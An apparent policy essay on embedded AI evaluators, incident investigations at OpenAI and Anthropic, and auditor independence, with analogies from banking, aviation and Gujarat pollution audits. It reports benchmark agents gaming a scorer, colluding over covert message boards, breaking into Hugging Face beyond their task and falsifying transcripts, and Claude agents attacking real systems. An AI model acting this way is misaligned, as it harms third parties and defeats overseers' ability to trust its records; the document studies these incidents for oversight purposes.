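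| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Researchers OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
| Excluded subjects | — | Anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Other training runs | Subjects outside the alignment tests | — |
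| Who sets the questions | METR | Apollo tests four agreed claims | METR, within the chosen run | Agreed scope | Agreed scope, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | METR, without approval | Apollo, in two reports | METR, after redaction | Transluce, but with no results on models that only staff use | Goodfire, as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, including some details of model architecture; METR can comment on each redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

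Apollo's four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator can refute each claim with evidence. The third claim, like the "every model" claim in the release-gate example, is much easier to refute than to confirm.

Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". The reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

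### What Apollo may do with an employee's statement

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule does little to limit technical findings. If an engineer says that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo knows where to look, and can check the training data for the effect and run its own tests.

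Organisational findings are much harder to publish under this rule. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered the team to stop investigating one kind of misbehaviour because of a launch date. Monitoring records might show that the investigations stopped that week, but the reason would be in internal messages or people's memories. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A second engineer's confirmation would presumably not count as independent proof, because it would also come from an employee discussion. So Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm something damaging about itself.

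The request could also expose the engineer. If only a few people on the approved list worked on that problem, OpenAI could probably guess who had spoken. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, says that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the list. Staff who remember the October dismissals may decide not to contact the assessors.

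Some rule of this kind is reasonable because evaluators who sit among employees will hear rumours, and a company should have a chance to correct them. An attestation also commits the company to a specific statement that others can test later, as METR's assurance checklist did. But readers will learn little if Apollo reports only that OpenAI declined to attest to something. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it asked for, how many OpenAI gave, and the general subject of each refusal.

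### Objections to Anthropic's terms

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access gives evaluators as many documents to review as an employee has, and that a team that also designs its own tests will leave something unreviewed. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

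METR can't read everything, as Krell says, but it doesn't need to. Six people could easily check a random sample of release decisions, which would probably reveal any common way of bypassing the gate. They are more likely to miss a rare event, or a problem that nobody would notice without following one team for weeks. The other evaluators listed in Anthropic's announcement only partly answer Krell's objection, because they have less access than METR.

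Gyges doubts METR's independence and its power. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR's record is some evidence against the first point. In May it published its view that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so METR did not lose its place over that criticism. Publishing a finding that delayed a major release would be a harder test. The second point is correct, since no law requires Anthropic to keep letting METR work inside the company.

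Redacting architecture details from METR's reports could matter for safety. If Anthropic adopted a design that revealed less of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, METR might notice that the reasoning had become harder to read but be unable to publish the cause. Anthropic says it keeps some information confidential because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Those are good reasons to keep design details out of a public report, but METR should still be able to warn readers that the reasoning had become a less reliable guide, without explaining why.

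### Objections to OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's critics mostly compare the November agreements with Altman's promise. NPR quotes Von Arx saying that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks talking to staff matters because it reveals an evaluator's blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

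OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its project with METR is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. In that proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approving the individual members of the teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms rest on terms that the parties have published.

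The most important gap, as Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description of the role. The assessors could all complete their work without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a model's safety review. Transluce's follow-on assessment would come closest to filling the gap, because OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results affect release decisions, though for now this is only a shared intention.

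OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

The reply about standards has some merit, but Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it agreed to broader terms a month earlier. One advantage of OpenAI's terms is that four groups with different skills will each examine a specific problem. A focused test of whether monitors can detect subversion may teach outsiders more than a general tour of the company would, but it can't replace a check of the company's conduct.

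### First reports

It is too early to judge either arrangement by its results. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it was already doing this kind of review before it had desks at Anthropic. The first review appeared only five days after the announcement, so most of the work on it must have come earlier.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. If the six weeks of on-site work began then, they would finish around the end of December, and Apollo's four months would end in March 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI has promised reports and further embedded projects.

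When the reports appear, readers can look for findings that an outsider could not have made, such as a difference between a written procedure and what the evaluators saw in practice over a week. They can also check whether the company fixed what the evaluators found. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability from the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

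### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place permanent teams of examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful because researchers and journalists have documented how those examiners failed. Unlike METR, bank examiners have the legal power to demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices and fine it if it doesn't.

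In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from the inside. Its president had asked him why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report, later released by a public inquiry, described employees who were afraid to speak up, sought consensus at the expense of clear findings, and deferred too much to the banks. One person told him they had seen examiners begin to side with the bank within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied mainly on interviews after a disaster, when people look for someone to blame, but his report shows that examiners can have both access and legal power and still hesitate to use them. METR might find it even harder to be firm, because its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. METR and Redwood have acknowledged a similar pressure at OpenAI. They told readers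 that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited their Hugging Face report.

Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the banks. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of its examiners inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one excerpt, the head of her team calls a Goldman deal "legal but shady". The examiners raised the matter gently when they met the bank, and Goldman kept the deal.

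The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings are first-hand evidence of how cautious the examiners were, but Segarra chose when to record, and they cover only one team. She describes an obstacle inside her own organisation, where an examiner's finding had no effect unless superiors supported it. Anthropic's promise not to block METR's reports would not protect a METR employee whose own managers wanted to soften a finding. METR could reduce this risk by letting the six embedded staff publish a dissent.

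Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but did not make the bank fix them. It failed in March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement but had not delivered it by then. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them, a position similar to that of Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. The review also supports Krell's concern about numbers. From 2016 to 2022, the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

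Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator can stop a training run or a release. The Federal Reserve could have forced changes at Silicon Valley Bank, but 31 findings still went unresolved.

METR has an advantage over the bank examiners because it can publish its findings while the problem still exists. Supervisory findings about American banks are confidential, so most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned of the 31 findings only after the collapse. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, California's attorney general could use it to bring a case under SB 53. But a report that appears months after an evaluator notices a weakness may be too late to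 prevent the harm, since a bank can fail in two days and the Hugging Face intrusion took about as long.

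## Investigating an incident back to its organisational causes

Unlike an embedded evaluator, an incident investigator always arrives after the event, but can start from something that definitely happened and trace it back through the decisions that allowed it. It is hard to keep going after finding the immediate cause, such as a pilot's mistake or a model's misbehaviour.

### From the crash to the airline's decisions

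On 10 March 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed just after takeoff from Dryden, a small Canadian airport, killing 24 of the 69 people aboard. The judge Virgil Moshansky led a public inquiry that is still a model for tracing an accident back to an organisation.

Investigators begin by preserving records, because people cleaning up after an incident can accidentally destroy evidence. They then build a timeline from dated evidence and mark its gaps. Next, they establish what the system did before asking who was responsible. At Dryden, for example, snow on the wings had prevented the jet from climbing.

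The next step is to ask which decisions made this possible and why they seemed reasonable at the time. The captain had taken off without asking anyone to clear the wings. But ground crews were not supposed to de-ice that type of jet with an engine running. Shutting down both engines would have stranded the aircraft and its passengers, because the jet's starting unit was broken and Dryden had no equipment to start the engines from outside. The airline had sent the aircraft there anyway. Each explanation leads to an earlier decision, often by someone else.

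Finally, investigators test each proposed remedy by asking whether it would have changed the outcome. Reminding pilots to check their wings might have helped a little, but captains would have kept facing the same choice until the airline stopped sending jets with that fault to airports like Dryden. Moshansky held the captain responsible for his decision but concluded that the air transport system had failed him by putting him in that position.

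### Finding causes without assigning blame

Under the international rules for civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame or liability. One reason is that people who expect punishment tend to say less. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but can't fine or prosecute anyone. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use many of the underlying facts. Regulators, prosecutors and courts deal with blame separately.

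The NTSB can investigate a crash whether or not the companies involved are willing to cooperate. It can enter the site, take the flight recorders, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they can't send lawyers as their representatives and don't write the analysis. The NTSB can only recommend remedies, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to it.

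No American agency appears to have these powers over AI incidents, so a developer decides whether to invite investigators and on what terms. California's suit against OpenAI could compel evidence, but its purpose is to establish liability, so the company has good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

### The intrusion in outline

The main independent account of the Hugging Face intrusion is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

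OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from a shared internal store, and some found a way to leave messages for one another there. The timeline below combines what the investigators established with what OpenAI told them. A dash marks a period for which the investigators describe no relevant action by OpenAI's staff.

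| Date in 2026 | Agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gain administrator access to the software store, where some are already exchanging messages | — |
| 4–6 July | Cause an outage through heavy use of the store | Open a security investigation, pause some evaluations, and switch to a fresh copy of the store, erasing the messages |
| 7 July | Begin new ExploitGym runs | Approve the restart |
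| 8–10 July | Set up new message boards and work together on ways to cheat the test | — |
| 11 July | Break into Hugging Face, with about 700 agents eventually taking part | — |
| 12 July | Stop running in large numbers at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish | — |
| 13 July | Lose their remaining access when Hugging Face locks them out | — |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

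### Which records the investigators received

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the incident. The investigators could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems.

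The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

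On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, and their final set had about 1,300. This time, they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The larger set made the findings more certain and also changed them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsifications. The ones they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. If they had published after the second visit, their answer on concealment would have left out the falsifications, which are among its most important facts.

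Other evidence was already gone or less reliable. When OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store on 6 July, it erased the earlier message board. Replacing the store was a sensible way to contain the problem, but staff could have saved the messages first. OpenAI collected the main set of messages on 20 July, after agents had again obtained administrator permissions on part of its systems. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

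### What they concluded

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into with the flaw agents are told to use. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them found the message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way, so they set out to fool it.

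The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the group. The agents tried to hide their cheating mostly from the scorer, and the investigators found only a few cases in which agents seemed to be deceiving people. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

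This account of the motive differs from earlier ones, such as The Decoder's in July, which described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, so storing the solutions more securely, as The Decoder's account suggests, would have left them with the same reason to attack.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks. OpenAI might then have had a misleadingly high score for its models' hacking ability, without an intrusion to prompt anyone to question it.

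### AI as the reader and the missing model

Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and write summaries, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model's reports filled well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches.

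GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Sol's summaries often took the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

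They could check some of Sol's work against other evidence. For example, they reconstructed the times of individual actions and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 of them, which matched to within a few minutes. Findings checked this way deserve more trust than the anecdotes about agents' reasoning that Sol selected. It would also have been useful to have an unrelated model read the same transcripts. OpenAI could have kept the transcripts confidential by running an openly available model on its own computers.

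The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". The investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

This prevented the most direct test of why the agents acted as they did. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating models' motives, recommends forming hypotheses from a model's written reasoning and then changing its environment to test them. An investigator could have given HPIM only solvable tasks, or told it nobody would read its transcript, and seen whether it still tried to break out. The answer matters because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains, a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and a simple filter that would stop an honest mistake would not stop a model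 deliberately evading control. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted model, someone could still run these tests in a secure setting.

### What transcripts can't explain

The transcripts help explain why the agents tried to cheat, but reveal much less about why OpenAI gave them the opportunity. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the records. The investigators had agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies.

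By the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had addressed the flaw that gave agents administrator access, but the agents needed only ordinary permission to install software to leave messages. They were communicating again within about a day. OpenAI's remedy dealt with one thing the agents had done in June, but it did not remove their ability to work together or their reason to cheat.

Whether the restart was reasonable depends on what the people who approved it knew. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. If the people who approved the restart knew this and had come to see it as normal, their decision resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying with damaged seals. If staff discovered the message boards only when they looked back after the attack, the failure was in monitoring.

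| Subject | What the investigators established | What remains unknown | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Testing resumed three days after the outage | Whether anyone needed the results by a certain date | The written approval, the project schedule and messages asking when tests could resume |
| Supervision | Most of the attack took place between Friday evening and Saturday evening in California | Who was on duty, which alarms they received and who could stop the runs | Duty rotas, alert logs and the record of what ended so many runs on 12 July |
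| Warnings | Agents were exchanging messages in June | Who knew before the restart, and whom they told | Notes from the security investigation of 5 July, and separate interviews with those involved |
| Test design | Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Why OpenAI ran such tasks for days with a shared software store, and whether anyone objected | Design documents, review comments and earlier test results |

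These decisions may have innocent explanations. Three days may have been enough to fix what staff understood to be an ordinary security flaw, and a benchmark's impossible tasks are hard to identify in advance. An investigator would have to interview the people who made the decisions and ask what alternatives they thought they had, as Moshansky did.

### METR's framework for root causes

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an investigation like this should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. METR's framework covers both the scope and character of the misbehaviour and its root causes.

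| What METR's framework asks for | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Identify the models, the conditions and the agents' reasoning | Done, with heavy reliance on AI summaries |
| Find out whether agents deceived people or colluded | Done for the available transcripts |
| Find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to the training that reinforced it | Out of scope |
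| Judge whether the planned remedies reach the causes | Out of scope |
| Run every model involved | Not possible for HPIM |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |

The framework also suggests searching the training data for similar incidents and, for a deeper investigation, removing parts of it to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind.

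Even a full investigation under this framework might stop before it reaches organisational causes. According to The Decoder, METR's root causes lie in how a developer trained and deployed a model. An investigator might establish that a stage of training had rewarded persistence regardless of the consequences, without asking who had noticed and why they carried on. Investigators could ask this in staff interviews, but only if the agreement with the developer allowed questions about management.

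### Critics' objections and the investigators' answers

The security blog flyingpenguin, one of the harshest critics, objects in *METR DFIR Role* (DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response) that OpenAI chose the dates, assembled the records, supplied the credits, hosted the investigators and could redact their report. The post adds that NTSB investigators "do not sit at the airline's desk" reading a flight recorder that the airline selected.

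The comparison with the NTSB is partly fair, because the NTSB also relies on an airline's experts. Working closely with OpenAI's researchers was therefore not a fault in itself. But the NTSB takes possession of the flight recorder, and the airline cannot cut anything from its report. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

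flyingpenguin is wrong to say that the investigators accepted OpenAI's records "as delivered". They tested how complete the records were, told OpenAI about the gaps, and looked for signs that agents had deleted messages. However, they had to take OpenAI's word for some things, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and the erasure of the messages on 6 July.

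The post also criticises the investigators for changing the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had disclosed these changes themselves, and wrote that they stood by their substantive conclusions. They said that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also defend their use of AI, arguing that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time available. That is true for a six-day investigation, but OpenAI could have given them more time or let in more investigators.

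The investigators regard the arrangement as an excellent precedent, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back twice. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", so the investigators were not trying to make it look minor. Their account of the agents is the best available, but their work can't show whether OpenAI managed the tests well or badly.

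### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, which reported the three break-ins by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explained that the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering records for METR's outside investigation, before METR had published anything, and found a fourth incident, from January.

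Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious. This search was far broader than the first, but it also relied on a model from the same family as those under investigation.

All four incidents happened in tests that the security company Irregular had built. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the January case an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried and failed eight times to leave the task, then attacked a real organisation's computer that it took to be part of the exercise.

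METR's terms for investigating these incidents are broader than those it had at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

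METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. An eight-week inquiry starting at Anthropic's announcement would have ended on 4 November, but the work may have started later or the parties may have extended it. METR published a review on 5 November, but it concerned Anthropic's automation of research and was separate from this inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. This is only weak evidence that METR had not finished, because the list also omits the August report on OpenAI.

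Evaluators can have the same problem in their own tests. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat any first scan as provisional.

Anthropic has already published its analysis of how the models reasoned. With access to staff, METR could also ask who was supposed to check that Irregular's tests were offline, why a model that would have given up had no way to do so, and whether anyone looked at the January transcript before August.

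## Who pays, chooses and requires the examiner

METR could investigate the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies invited it. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be lenient. Economists have tested whether examiners become more honest when the company they examine no longer chooses or pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

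### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with many formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than the cost of taking all the readings, so some auditors were probably making numbers up.

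The researchers and the regulator selected 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
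- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at some plants that were under the old rules. They found that 56% of readings met the legal limit, while the auditors had reported that about 85% did. For airborne particles, the auditors put 73% of these plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

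Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' compliance rate and the engineers' shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting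 the electricity, for them.

The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that auditors became more honest than that factories became much cleaner.

### Which parts of the reform would carry over to AI

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two changes hint that the accuracy bonus and the engineers' checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules where engineers had recently checked their work. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus or these checks, so something else could have caused the changes.

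Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats the readings. Higher pay without checks gives the auditor no added reason to report accurately, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. English local government offers some support for the last point. A national body has long appointed the auditors of most councils, but an official review in 2020 found the fees at least 25% too low. In 2023, auditors finished only about 1% of council audits by the deadline.

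Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to apply to AI. A second team could rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, or draw its own sample of release records. But nobody can verify a judgement such as "the risk is low" by repeating a measurement, so an accuracy bonus would reward an evaluator only for the parts of a report that someone can check.

Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and several dozen audit firms, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators with the skills and security to examine them. A random draw might assign a biology specialist to investigate a network intrusion. An independent body could instead choose an evaluator for each job from a list of qualified ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, which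 would suit audits of AI developers.

The reform also relied on a regulator that could shut a factory down. An honest report on an AI developer may change nothing if nobody can penalise the developer for the problems it reveals.

In Gujarat, the clearest warning sign was an audit priced below the cost of the work. Outsiders can look for the equivalent in AI, such as a short testing period. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, but unlike the Gujarat auditors, it reported what it had been unable to do.

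### Bias that auditors do not notice

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their readings were false. Other research concerns auditors who believe they are being fair. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Bazerman and colleagues argue that impartiality is psychologically impossible when a company's management hires and pays the auditor. In the experiments they review, people who were supposed to judge impartially unintentionally favoured the conclusion that suited them.

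Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore developed the argument in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, after the Enron scandal. They described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside party had. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though there was no real client or fee.

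The three also doubted two popular remedies. According to the accounting professor James Martin's summary of their article, stricter standards are unlikely to help because a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, and disclosing a conflict of interest may even make the bias worse. Moore and Loewenstein later tested the effect of disclosure with Daylian Cain. They asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the other person guessed too high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to correct for the inflation.

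"Impossible" is too strong. Auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them, and a laboratory exercise lasts only minutes and puts no professional reputation at stake. But AI evaluators work with more ambiguity than accountants do. METR had to decide whether Anthropic's reasoning had "significant issues" and whether a risk was "very low", and no accepted rule defines either threshold. An evaluator in that position could soften a conclusion without realising it.

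A statement such as "we have no conflict of interest" or "the company did not influence our conclusions" is useful evidence of what the evaluator believes, but it would not reveal a bias the evaluator is unaware of.

### How METR and Accenture are funded

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers' money. According to Wijk and colleagues, it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation but no payment. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a philanthropic funding programme), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

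In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledges that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It is open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, but not from senior decision-makers, as long as these donations make up less than half of its funding. That is a generous limit, because losing even a third of its income would hurt a small nonprofit. Several developers also give METR continuing free access for its research, even when it is not evaluating their models.

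Free access is worth more to METR than the money it saves. METR could replace free credits with a grant, but no donor can give it access to a model that a developer keeps internal. The AI Evaluator Forum bars payment that depends on findings, the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back.

Accenture's position at Anthropic is more awkward. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales. Accounting had the same problem. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. American law has since restricted the other services auditors may sell to the public companies they audit.

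Accenture may still be useful, since a large consulting firm knows how to examine procedures, and Anthropic has disclosed the relationship. But a favourable report from Accenture should carry less weight than the same report from METR, and an unfavourable one should carry more.

### Five ways to pay an examiner

Having the developer pay is the simplest arrangement. It puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and funding grows with the number of models that need examining. But this arrangement failed in Gujarat. Banning fees that depend on the result would not have fixed it, because a lenient auditor would still have won more work the following year.

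Under a pooled fund, the industry would still pay for audits, but no company would pay its own auditor directly. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its computing power, and an independent board would appoint and pay the auditors. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. American accounting already has a similar levy, which funds the body that inspects auditors. The board matters more than the levy, because if the developers appointed its members, they would collectively be choosing their own auditors.

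Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse a developer's terms without going bankrupt, but it creates other dependencies. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. A nonprofit with one dominant donor has to think about what that donor wants. Wealthy donors may also hold shares in AI companies. For example, Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, was an early investor in Anthropic.

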